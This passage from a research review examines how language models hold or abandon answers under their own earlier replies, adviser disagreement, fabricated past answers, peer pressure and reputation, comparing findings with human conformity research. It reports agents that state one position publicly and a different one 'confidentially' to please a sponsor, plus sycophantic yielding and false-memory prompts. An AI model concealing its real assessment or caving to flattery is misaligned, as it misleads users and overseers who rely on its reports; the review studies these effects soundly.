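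This complicates any experiment in which a model writes something and then gives its opinion. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him, with an instruction to ignore the essay. Its ratings still moved towards the essay's position, and moved further when the prompt had offered it a free choice of which essay to write. They interpret this as a functional analogue of human selfhood.

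In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues object that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers even if the model has nothing like a self. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that the model mimicked human dissonance, and they offer new data against the objection. The objection could apply to their original experiment, because offering the model a choice also changed the wording of the prompt. The comparison with people is also less secure than it looked, since the 39 laboratories found no added effect of choice.

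### The same question twice

A cleaner test compares a model's responses to the same question with and without its earlier answer in the context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model got about three-quarters of these questions right.

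A second prompt repeated the question. Half of its versions included the model's first answer ("My answer is b"), and the other half had "xx" in place of the letter. The prompt also described another language model, trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100%. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no visible answer because its answer appeared as "xx". The experimenters invented the adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy. Two display conditions, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy gave 36 versions of the second prompt, and Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions once in every version.

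Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model gave to each answer letter. They first divided the model's raw scores by 3.3, the constant that made Gemma's confidence best match its accuracy. They could record the model's confidence in its first answer and then ask the question again without that answer in the context, which nobody can do with a person.

| Gemma 3 12B | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
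|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all trials | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Excess confidence with no advice | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Excess confidence after agreeing advice | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Excess confidence after opposing advice | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Excess confidence is the average difference between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence Bayes' rule would give it. With no advice and its answer hidden, Gemma was almost perfectly calibrated. It showed choice-supportive bias, as psychologists define it, once the answer was visible. Its confidence rose by 0.21 and it never changed its mind, although the prompt contained no new information about the city.

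Three other models also showed the bias. The larger Gemma 3 27B changed its answer 16.7 percentage points less often when the answer was visible, and GPT-4o 15.3 points less often. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed 42.6% of hidden answers and 18.1% of visible ones. But when the advice opposed its answer, GPT-4o changed it almost as often with the answer visible (83.8% of trials) as with it hidden (87.9%). A small DeepSeek model could not use the advice and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it. All these models belong to earlier generations, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

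### Copying, context and ownership

A model might stick to a visible answer simply by copying it, without rereading the question. To check, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer correctly, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the substituted answer in 74.5% of trials and its own in only 8.8%. A model that only copied would have kept both equally often. However, Gemma kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of trials, and copying might matter more on harder questions.

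Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models stick to a visible answer because they give more weight to anything in the context than to knowledge stored in their weights, such as the latitudes of cities. They invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that the answer and the facts were both in the context. Gemma changed its mind in 17.2% of trials with its answer shown and 33.2% with it hidden. A general preference for text in the context can't explain that difference. It is less certain whether it explains part of the original bias, because the main text reports no significant change in the size of the bias, while a figure caption describes it as significantly lower.

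As a control, Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma the same kind of first answer but credited it to another language model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. They conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself and that a visible answer does not have the same effect when it comes from another model.

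However, besides attributing the answer to another model, the new prompt included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma, so the warning may account for some of the effect. A prompt that attributed the answer to Gemma and included the same warning about Gemma's accuracy would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of changing the attribution.

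### When the adviser disagrees

Gemma also gave opposing advice far too much weight. Suppose it has a confidence of 0.80 in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time answers a. If b is correct, the adviser had a 30% chance of making this mistake. If a is correct, the adviser had a 70% chance of getting it right. Bayes' rule gives

P(b | adviser says a) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

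Under Bayes' rule, confidence in b should fall by 0.17 from 0.80, and b should remain the better answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. A fall that large would take confidence in b to about 0.37, and the answer would change to a. This is only an illustration, because 2.58 is an average and the real ratio varied with the model's confidence and the adviser's accuracy.

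Gemma switched to an adviser's answer more readily than Bayes' rule justifies. Under that rule, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. An adviser who is 70% accurate should therefore overturn only answers held with a confidence below 0.70, but Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above about 0.96. With an adviser who was 60% accurate, the threshold was 0.92. Gemma should have ignored an adviser described as no better than chance, but it still switched more than half the time when its confidence was below 0.77.

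Advice that agreed with Gemma's first answer had nearly the right effect, moving its confidence only 1.10 times as far as Bayes' rule implies. Gemma gave too much weight only to advice that disagreed. This counts against two familiar explanations. Confirmation bias would make a model give too much weight to agreement. Sycophancy, which may come from training on human approval, would make it give too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, according to Kumaran and colleagues.

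With its answer visible, Gemma still overreacted to disagreement by a factor of 2.0, but the confidence it gained from seeing the answer offset much of this. In the worked example, a fall of 0.34 and a gain of 0.21 would leave its confidence at about 0.67, close to the correct 0.63. The two errors also nearly cancelled in the larger Gemma model. After opposing advice, its confidence was on average 0.01 too high when it saw its answer and 0.34 too low when it didn't. The errors did not cancel in GPT-4o, whose confidence was 0.25 too low even with its answer visible. Removing choice-supportive bias from the Gemma models without correcting their overreaction would make them worse at handling disagreement.

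Kumaran and colleagues then built a statistical model that predicts Gemma's behaviour from its initial confidence, the advice and whether it could see its initial answer. They fitted the model to four-option general-knowledge questions. It also predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of mind on school mathematics problems, so the two tendencies are not limited to questions about latitude.

### An answer the model never gave

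In Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment, the visible answer was the model's own. In the second study of their work on moral dilemmas, Wang and Koch made up the earlier answer. They chose a position on the seven-point scale that the model had not preferred and added a line such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." They counted the position as adopted if the model then gave it a higher probability than the one it had originally preferred.

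In other versions, the line attributed the same position to the user or to another AI assistant, or contained a request to consider the position carefully. Whenever a model adopted the position, it then received a prompt with an argument for its original answer.

| Model | Own earlier answer | User's earlier answer | Another AI's earlier answer | "Consider position 3" | Adopted positions that survived |
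|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 44% | 17% | 76% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 11% | 8% | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 13% | 14% | 73% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% | 47% |

The first four columns of figures give the share of trials in which the model adopted the position. The figures for the user and the other AI come from a parallel experiment, where the rates for the model's own answer were within two points of those shown.

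Three older models adopted 80 to 100% of the positions that the prompt presented as their own. The five models that Wang and Koch call newer adopted 12 to 42%. Wang and Koch include Phi-4 in this newer group but count it as older in their study of distance. All eight models adopted a position more often when the prompt presented it as their own answer than when it presented it as another AI's. The difference ranged from about 5 percentage points in GPT-5.4 to 74 in GPT-4o.

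The newer models could still be influenced. Asking them to consider a position had a much larger effect than presenting it as their earlier answer, with rates from 53 to 97%. They may have treated the suggestion as a request from the user to choose that position. A commitment theory doesn't explain this result, because a reminder of a past choice should influence a person who defends that choice more than a bare suggestion does.

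Wang and Koch also tested which words made the difference, using 20 dilemmas and four models. They kept or removed "Note that" and "your", and compared the results with a neutral line about "an earlier response". Across the four models combined, "your" significantly raised the adoption rate, while removing only "Note that" had no significant effect. They conclude that the possessive causes the self-attribution effect.

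The results for individual models support a narrower claim, that one word can make some models treat an answer as their own, though sometimes only when combined with other wording. In Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough by itself, raising the rate to 36% from 10% with the neutral line. GPT-4o needed both "your" and "Note that". Its rate was 81% with both, 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that" and 11% with neither. The wording made little difference in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

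After the counterarguments, seven models kept 26 to 47% of the positions they had adopted, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. Wang and Koch describe the adopted positions as remarkably durable and write that a counterargument dislodges them in only a minority of cases, but by their own figures, this is true only of Qwen-2.5.

The positions that survived counterarguments are also weak evidence of commitment. Each counterargument came in a separate conversation, which repeated the false reminder but left out the model's reply to it. The model had no record of having adopted the position, so it could not have been defending that decision. It was responding to the reminder and the counterargument together, and a reminder that had worked once on a dilemma was likely to work on it again. In GPT-4o, the survival rate was also similar, at 23 to 32%, whether the reminder called the position a memory, an instruction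 or a suggestion.

Wang and Koch's study of distance included a reminder of the model's real answer at every distance. The reminder therefore can't explain why distant arguments closed less of the gap, but it may have reduced how far the models moved overall.

Models are less likely to accept an invented answer as their own when the context contains their real one. In the part of his study on models, Wu asked 15 of them to pick the better of two replies and give reasons, then calmly told them they had chosen the other. Nine accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33%. When he initially asked for only a letter, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu attributes detection to shallow text matching. That may be right for DeepSeek-R1, but six models almost always detected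 the false account even when the only record of their choice was a single letter.

The models could retrieve their earlier choice from the record, but this hardly strengthened their resistance to changing it. When Wu described the choice correctly but openly pressed them to change it, the median model did so in 91.4% of trials.

### Bias or reasonable trust?

People often have good reason to trust an earlier answer. A doctor who settled on a diagnosis after an hour with the patient's file should not abandon it just because she can no longer recall every test result. Fleming and Daw proposed in 2017 that people similarly use their own choices as evidence when they judge how confident to be, because a choice can reflect information they can't access directly when making that judgement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a language model uses its earlier answer in the same way when that answer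 is visible to it.

That justification fails in their own experiment. Gemma's first answer was a single letter, drawn from probabilities that it could compute again from the same question and weights, so the letter carried no information that the model had since lost. Treating the letter as further evidence counts the same knowledge twice. If a model with a confidence of 0.80 treated its own answer as the independent opinion of an adviser who is right 75% of the time, Bayes' rule would raise its confidence to 0.92, when it should stay at 0.80.

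Gemma's treatment of the other model's answer makes the error clearer. An answer from a different model is at least partly independent, so it deserves some weight even if nobody has stated that model's accuracy. Yet Gemma was no more likely to keep such an answer when it could see it, although it gave extra weight to its own earlier answer, which added no new information.

It can be sensible for a model to keep its earlier answer even when it has no good reason to become more confident in it. When GPT-4o received no advice and could not see its earlier answer, it changed its mind in 35.2% of trials, mostly because of randomness in sampling and small differences in the prompt. When it could see the answer, the rate was 0.7%. Users gain nothing when a model switches back and forth on the same evidence. They are harmed when the added confidence makes the model discount a good objection.

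An earlier answer also deserves more trust when the model reached it under better conditions, such as after working through a long calculation or with a document that is no longer in the context. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related situation, in which a Qwen model and a GPT model could each see how a copy of itself had decided the same case without information about race and gender. Both overwhelmingly followed the copy. This was reasonable because the copy's decision could not have depended on the details the models were trying to ignore.

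These reasons all apply only if the model gave the answer. In Wang and Koch's trials, the model had never given it. A user who writes "your previous answer was 3" can exploit the same trust without offering any argument for 3.

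## Reputation and social disapproval

The councillor who called the bridge safe risks disapproval however she answers the engineer. The local paper can call her unreliable if she reverses herself, and residents who have seen the cracks may turn against her if she stands firm. Other people's opinions can therefore lead someone to keep a position or abandon it. Language models also yield to groups, some only when the whole group disagrees with them. But a model usually argues with a stranger, keeps no memory of the conversation and loses nothing by changing its answer, so it is unclear how either kind of disapproval would harm it.

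### Two costs that pull in opposite directions

In a 1951 experiment, Stanley Schachter had groups discuss how to treat a young offender and planted three actors in each. One agreed with the group, one disagreed throughout, and one disagreed at first and then switched to the group's view. Afterwards, members liked the persistent dissenter least. They liked the actor who switched about as much as the one who had agreed from the start.

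Someone who has taken a position in public has the opposite worry, because abandoning it can make them look weak or unreliable. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), measured how well an earlier commitment helps people resist a group's influence. They objected that most researchers had used "group" influence to cover many different social factors, and they distinguished two: normative influence, where people conform to meet others' expectations, and informational influence, where they accept what others say as evidence about the world.

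In one experiment, students judged the lengths of lines while three other people unanimously gave wrong answers. Some students sat in a room with the other three, who were actors. The rest sat in separate cubicles, where lights showed the others' supposed answers and nobody could tell who had given which answer. Some of the students in cubicles wrote down their own judgement before they saw any lights.

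| What students in cubicles did first | Judgements that followed the group's error |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | about 25% |
| Wrote their answer on a pad and erased it after each trial | about 16% |
| Wrote it on paper that they would throw away | about 6% |
| Wrote it on paper that they signed and handed in | about 6% |

Fear of disapproval can't fully explain the first figure, since nobody could trace an answer to the student who gave it. Sitting face to face raised the figure only to about 30%. A theory based on reputation also has trouble explaining the last two rows, because signing an answer protected students no better than writing one that nobody else would read. However, so few students erred in either condition that a small advantage for signing could have gone unnoticed. Still, the desire to be consistent with oneself seems to account for much of what looks like concern for reputation.

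In Solomon Asch's line task, each participant announced a judgement aloud just after a group of peers had given a wrong one. Participants repeated the group's error 32% of the time, and 75% did so at least once, according to FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter in an open textbook. With a partner who gave the right answer, the rate fell to 5%. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch's account for general readers in Scientific American, reports that a single opponent had almost no effect, while three had nearly as much effect as a larger group. Breaking the group's unanimity reduced conformity even when the partner gave a different wrong answer.

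Research on accountability explains when concern about disapproval leads people to change their views and when it leads them to resist. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed this research in 1999, defined accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's views to others. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards it. If they don't know and have not yet taken a position, they tend to consider the objections a critic might raise. But once they have committed themselves, they tend to defend what they said. The councillor learned about the cracks after the paper had printed her words, so accountability would make her more stubborn. These opposing effects may partly explain why Johnson and Eagly found that concern about how they appeared made people only slightly harder to persuade.

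### Public compliance and private acceptance

Someone who yields to a group may only say they agree (public compliance) or may come to hold the view (private acceptance), and an observer can't tell which. Herbert Kelman separated the two in an experiment he published in 1958. Black college students in the United States heard a recorded speaker argue that some Black colleges should remain all-Black even if the courts ended segregation. Kelman presented the speaker as someone who controlled the college's funding, as someone the students admired, or as an expert.

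The students gave their opinions under their own names, then anonymously, and once more a week or two later. Those who had heard the funder agreed mainly when he would see their answers. Kelman called this compliance. Those who had heard the admired speaker also agreed in private, but their agreement depended on their tie to him. Kelman called this identification. Those who had heard the expert continued to agree, even when nothing reminded them of the speaker. Kelman called this internalisation.

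BCcampus' textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* links private acceptance to informational influence, because people who treat a group as a source of evidence normally come to believe it. Leon Mann later described ingratiation, a kind of conformity that needs no group pressure. Simply Psychology explains that people who ingratiate agree to win favour rather than to avoid rejection. A sycophantic chatbot's agreement resembles ingratiation more than it resembles the conformity in Asch's experiment, since the user may have applied no pressure.

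Kelman's design varied who would see the answer and how much time had passed. Only the first has a close counterpart in a language model, because restarting the conversation removes whatever the speaker said.

### What a model could stand to lose

A user may think less of a chatbot that reverses itself, but that opinion doesn't carry over to the model's next conversation. A model could still behave as if disapproval mattered, because it learned from people who care about it or because training rewarded agreeable replies.

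The developer does have a reputation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it had become too flattering. A developer can also lose customers if its model contradicts itself or refuses to admit an error, so it faces both of the risks that people face. But the developer can respond only by changing the model's training or instructions. Similarly, a shop may train its staff to be polite to protect its reputation, and an assistant on her last day will still follow that training even though she has nothing to lose by being rude.

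Agents that work together repeatedly come closer to having reputations of their own if someone keeps a record and puts it in their context. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a record makes an agent more persuasive. They showed three small models an argument from a peer who disagreed with them. They described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions.

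Giving the peer a strong record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the model's own by about 1.8 in Qwen3.5-9B, 2.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. Describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary person multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. In all three models, a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. An agent's record can therefore affect how others treat it. The experiment did not test whether an agent would defend a bad answer to protect its record.

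### Three peers for or against

In their third study, Wang and Koch had a model judge a moral dilemma, then assigned positions to three other copies of it. After these copies argued for their positions, the first copy judged the dilemma again. The number of copies on the first copy's side ranged from three to none. The study covered seven models and left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because of the cost of sampling its answers. The table shows how the probability of the first answer changed in four of the seven models.

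| Model | Three peers for | One for, two against | Three against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPT-4o | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +0.17 | +0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.32 | +0.39 | +0.25 |

Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, which Wang and Koch call the less capable models, lost confidence as more of their three peers opposed them. Phi-4's confidence fell by 0.07 when the first opponent replaced a supporter and by 0.27 with each of the next two, although Wang and Koch describe the decline in both models as almost linear. The other five models gained confidence in their first answer even when two peers opposed them. When all three did, GPT-4o, Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-5.4 lost confidence, while GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 still gained some.

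Wang and Koch also counted a model as conforming if its first answer ended with a probability below 0.5. Against three opponents, the five more capable models conformed in 41.5% of trials and the two weaker ones in 91.5%. GPT-5.4 was a large exception among the more capable models, losing 0.38 in probability, about as much as Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 (0.39). The cut-off also makes models that start out confident less likely to count as conforming. One that begins at 0.95 can lose 0.38 and stay above 0.5, while one that begins at 0.55 falls below it after losing only a little more than 0.05. Wang and Koch point out that the more capable models also tend to be newer and that the weaker group has only two members.

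The value of a single ally recalls Asch's result, but three of the five stronger models were more confident with one ally and two opponents than with three allies. Asch's findings do not predict this. Perhaps the model refutes the opposing argument, and the refutation then supports its first answer. It is also unclear how much confidence the models would have gained without any peers, because none of the four conditions tested a model answering again on its own.

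Unlike Asch's groups, the peers in Wang and Koch's study gave reasons along with their answers. A model that yielded to three peers may have been persuaded by their arguments, which would be informational influence. Wang and Koch did not ask for a private answer, so their results can't distinguish compliance from acceptance.

### On and off the record

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two agents running the same model debate whether to grant a promotion, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Each agent had a role, such as a junior researcher facing a senior colleague, and the roles gave them reasons to disagree. At each turn, an agent gave a public answer, which the other agent would see, and one that the prompt described as confidential. Only the public answer entered the shared history.

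In some runs, the prompt added past dealings that gave one agent something to lose by disagreeing, such as support from a sponsor. In others, it added expected future dealings, such as a grant application that would benefit from the publication. The table shows how often that agent's public and confidential positions differed, for six of the ten models and on average. Each figure for a single model comes from about 75 turns.

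| Model | No added dealings | Past dealings | Future dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Mean of all ten models | 2.8% | 45.6% | 34.1% |

The average across both kinds of dealings was 39.9%. Agents often moved publicly towards the view of the person whose support they needed, while their confidential answers remained more sceptical. In the promotion scenario, one agent wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence" and that the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient.

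Public and confidential positions rarely differed without the added dealings, so an audience alone made little difference. They differed in only 0.5% of cases when those dealings instead favoured the view that suited the agent's own role. The models, like Kelman's students, therefore responded when their position was visible and being candid had a downside.

However, the reputation at stake belonged to the role the model was playing, and the model may have been imitating people who defer to a sponsor in public and complain in private. The comparison of past and future dealings fits this explanation. A good reputation helps only in the future, so an agent protecting its own interests should care most about future dealings. Past dealings had the larger effect on average, although the effect of future dealings lasted somewhat better over the five rounds. People also repay old favours, so the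 comparison doesn't rule out a human-like sense of obligation.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential answer as a second kind of output. They don't claim that it reveals the model's beliefs, and it doesn't show them directly.

Models can also express more or less agreement without changing their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had small committees of models debate political and social questions under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Members reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5 to 19.3% under hostile ones, depending on the committee. Yet they chose the same option in their first and last answers to the question in 92.2 to 96.6% of cases. A model's agreeable tone is therefore poor evidence that anyone has persuaded it.

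### A premise that remains after the answer changes

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for disagreement in the internal computation of models that had gone along with a group. Their questions required an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and then to Madrid. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all said "Rome" and the model answered again, with nobody mentioning Spain or Italy.

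A language model processes text in a series of layers. Ni and Zou used a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates the activity in a layer into words the model is poised to produce. They checked whether "Spain" ranked among the top 100 of the more than 128,000 pieces of text in the model's vocabulary. The reading is

R = H(original premise) − H(unrelated premise)

where H is how often a premise reached the top 100, averaged over layers they had chosen in advance. A reading of 0 means that the original premise was no more present than an unrelated country or city would be. The table gives readings only for models that had adopted the group's answer. The last two columns come from a version in which the words "(answer submitted)" replaced the model's first answer.

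| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Reading | Gave in, first answer hidden | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the four models clearly still represented the original premise while giving the group's answer. Llama did so only when its first answer was hidden. Because the premise appeared even when the models' first answers were hidden, they must have been able to work it out again from the question, so it need not be a belief that persisted under pressure from the group.

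Hiding the first answer made Qwen3.5-4B give in about eleven times as often. The effect resembles the one in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, where students who had written nothing down were the most likely to follow the group. Llama gave in less often when its first answer was hidden, so a visible answer doesn't help every model resist a group.

Ni and Zou also tested whether models that had given in could still use the original premise, by strengthening the internal pattern for it. In Qwen3.5-4B, this brought back the original answer in 41% of attempts, compared with 8% when they strengthened the pattern for an unrelated premise. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error touched. There was no such effect in Gemma or Llama. These tests were exploratory, and they chose the most effective strength after seeing the results.

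They conclude that the Qwen models look like cases of public compliance without private acceptance. The evidence is suggestive, but models that gave in also represented the premise behind the group's answer, with readings of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 in Gemma and 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B. If a represented premise counted as a belief, these models would on average have believed both sides.

### A result that points the other way

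Batra and colleagues seem to have found the opposite pattern. They had three copies of a model debate 2,400 questions and compared them with copies that reconsidered the same questions alone. On public policy and moral trade-offs, Qwen3.5-9B's "private" answers changed 15 to 20 percentage points more often during debate than its written ones. In Kelman's terms, this would be acceptance without compliance, as if the model had privately adopted its peers' view but kept defending its old one in public.

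People do sometimes change their private views while still agreeing with the majority in public, and Serge Moscovici argued that a persistent minority can cause this. But "private" means something different in this experiment than in the other two. Batra and colleagues added the opening words of a final answer to the model's context and recorded the probability of each option letter as the next piece of text. This measures which answer the model would give if it had to answer at once, rather than what it would tell a confidant or whether a premise is present in its earlier layers.

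A forced answer of this kind can't reveal public compliance, because a model about to go along with its peers against its better judgement would already be about to write their letter. Ni and Zou met a similar problem when they first tried to read answer letters inside a model. They had a coordinator tell the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer, then looked for the model's own letter at the point where it answered. Their method ranked that letter first in none of 1,000 cases, although they knew the model preferred it.

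Batra and colleagues' comparison with models working alone further weakens the apparent conflict. On the same kinds of questions, forced answers changed up to 19 percentage points less often in debate than without communication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that written answers changed in 10% of debates and forced answers in 28%, but that forced answers changed in 40% of cases when the model worked alone. The forced, private answers would have changed more often than the written, public ones, yet the peers would have made the private answers more stable. An answer forced before the model has reasoned may simply vary more than one it writes after reasoning. The result also concerns only one of the three models in the study.

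The three experiments also measure different things. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues compared two answers given at the same moment to different audiences. Ni and Zou selected models that had given in and looked for a trace of the earlier premise. Batra and colleagues counted how often two kinds of answer changed during a debate. A single model could produce all three results. It might flatter a sponsor in public, still compute "Spain" while saying "Rome", and give unstable answers when forced to choose before reasoning. Subtracting one of these percentages from another doesn't show how much a model conceals.

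### What an internal reading can show about belief

Reading a model's internal state can show that a piece of information was present when the model answered. If changing that information changes the answer, the evidence is stronger, because it shows that the model can use it. Neither result shows that the model endorses the information. A person who has accepted a new answer can still think of the old one whenever she reads the question.

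The absence of a reading shows even less. In a control condition, Ni and Zou's coordinator required every agent to give a particular answer whatever it believed. The reading of the original premise fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other three models, although nobody had given them a reason to change their minds. A model that has been told what to say may not work out its own answer, so the absence of a reading can't distinguish a persuaded model from an obedient one.

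Internal readings are not always more accurate than stated answers, either. Ni and Zou let three copies of a model debate freely and compared a vote based on what the copies said after the first round of discussion with a vote based on the internal readings. In Qwen3.5-4B, the stated vote was right 76% of the time and the internal vote 71%. In the other three models, the stated vote was at least as accurate as the internal one.

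The best evidence of acceptance would come from what the model does next. After a model has joined its peers in saying that the capital of Spain is Rome, a researcher could privately ask it to book a flight to Spain's capital. If the model booked a flight to Madrid, it would have complied only in public. Booking one to Rome would show that it had accepted the group's answer at least far enough to act on it. That acceptance would last only until the conversation ended, whereas Kelman's students still agreed with the expert a week or two later.

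## Fatigue, effort and long conversations

Negotiators sometimes drag talks out late into the night because they expect tired opponents to give way. Suppose a union organiser spends ten hours refusing a clause that limits strikes, then accepts it at midnight without being offered anything new. According to one psychological theory, each refusal used up some of the capacity she needed for the next. A language model has no such capacity, but it may also change its answer after a user has pressed the same point several times. Researchers who follow models turn by turn find that most of the yielding comes early. If fatigue were the cause, most of it would come late, although early yielding can hide a slower erosion of resistance.

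### Self-control as a limited supply

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that all acts of self-control draw on a single limited resource. Baumeister called the state in which this resource has been run down ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, people who had to eat radishes and leave freshly baked biscuits alone gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle than people who were allowed to eat the biscuits.

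In *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007) applied the idea to persuasion. They reasoned that counterarguing takes active control, so earlier exertion should leave less capacity for it. In their experiments, people who had just done a task that demanded self-control were easier to persuade, particularly with weak arguments. Other researchers used the same idea to explain why salespeople often make one request before the one they care about. They proposed that dealing with the first request leaves the customer with less self-control for refusing the second.

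The evidence for depletion then weakened. Psychologists usually report the effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A 2010 meta-analysis put it at 0.62, meaning a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 67% of the time. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) repeated one depletion experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found a d of 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. At 0.04, the depleted person would do worse about 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

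Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that few earlier studies had used the task chosen for the replication. Discover Magazine's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* accepts this point but questions whether they would have objected if the results had been positive. Vohs and her colleagues published their own replication in 2021, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, and found a statistically non-significant effect size (d) of 0.06. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), with 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants, reports the most favourable result, a significant d of 0.10 that rose to 0.16 without participants who might have responded at random. If the effect exists, it is much smaller than psychologists once believed.

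These replications measured performance on laboratory tasks, such as looking away from a target that appears on a screen, so they don't directly test whether depletion makes people easier to persuade. *When attitudes and habits don't correspond* reports three studies that did test this, with 98, 104 and 137 participants. Depleted participants agreed more with a persuasive message but did not change their behaviour more. The samples are small compared with those of the replications, and the studies rely on the same disputed manipulation.

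People seem to lose self-control over time, but *Beyond Limited Resources* points out that psychologists still don't understand well how or why. The organiser may give in at midnight because she no longer cares enough about the clause to keep arguing, even though she still could. The comparison "people wear down and models don't" therefore assumes an account of people that may be wrong.

### Motivation and ability to scrutinise an argument

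The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, accounts for effort without assuming a limited supply of it. People who elaborate, meaning they think about the content of a message, respond to the quality of its arguments. Others may still change their minds, but they rely on simple cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments.

Elaboration requires both motivation, which can come from ego-involvement, and ability, which depends on knowledge, time and freedom from distraction. The organiser may care deeply about the clause and still fail to scrutinise it if she has only two minutes to read it in a noisy room.

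On this account, losing the ability to think about a message can make people easier or harder to persuade, depending on how strong its arguments are. In 1976, Petty and two colleagues distracted students who were listening to a message. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive, because the students produced fewer objections, and made strong arguments less persuasive, because they produced fewer favourable thoughts. A tired listener should likewise become worse at telling good arguments from bad, so the organiser at midnight might accept a poor clause and turn down a good one.

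Some ways of resisting take little thought. An organiser too exhausted to find a flaw in the clause can still refuse to agree to anything until morning. Valli and Nai (2022), in *Let Me Think about It*, observe that researchers have often equated resistance with counterarguing. They compare eight strategies and examine how each works with different amounts of elaboration.

### What effort means in a model

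A language model runs the same layers, with the same weights, for every piece of text it produces. The ten-thousandth word of a conversation gets at least as much computation as the tenth, and usually slightly more because the model has more earlier text to process. Rejecting a user's claim takes as much computation as accepting it in a reply of the same length. None of this uses up a reserve that the model would need rest to restore.

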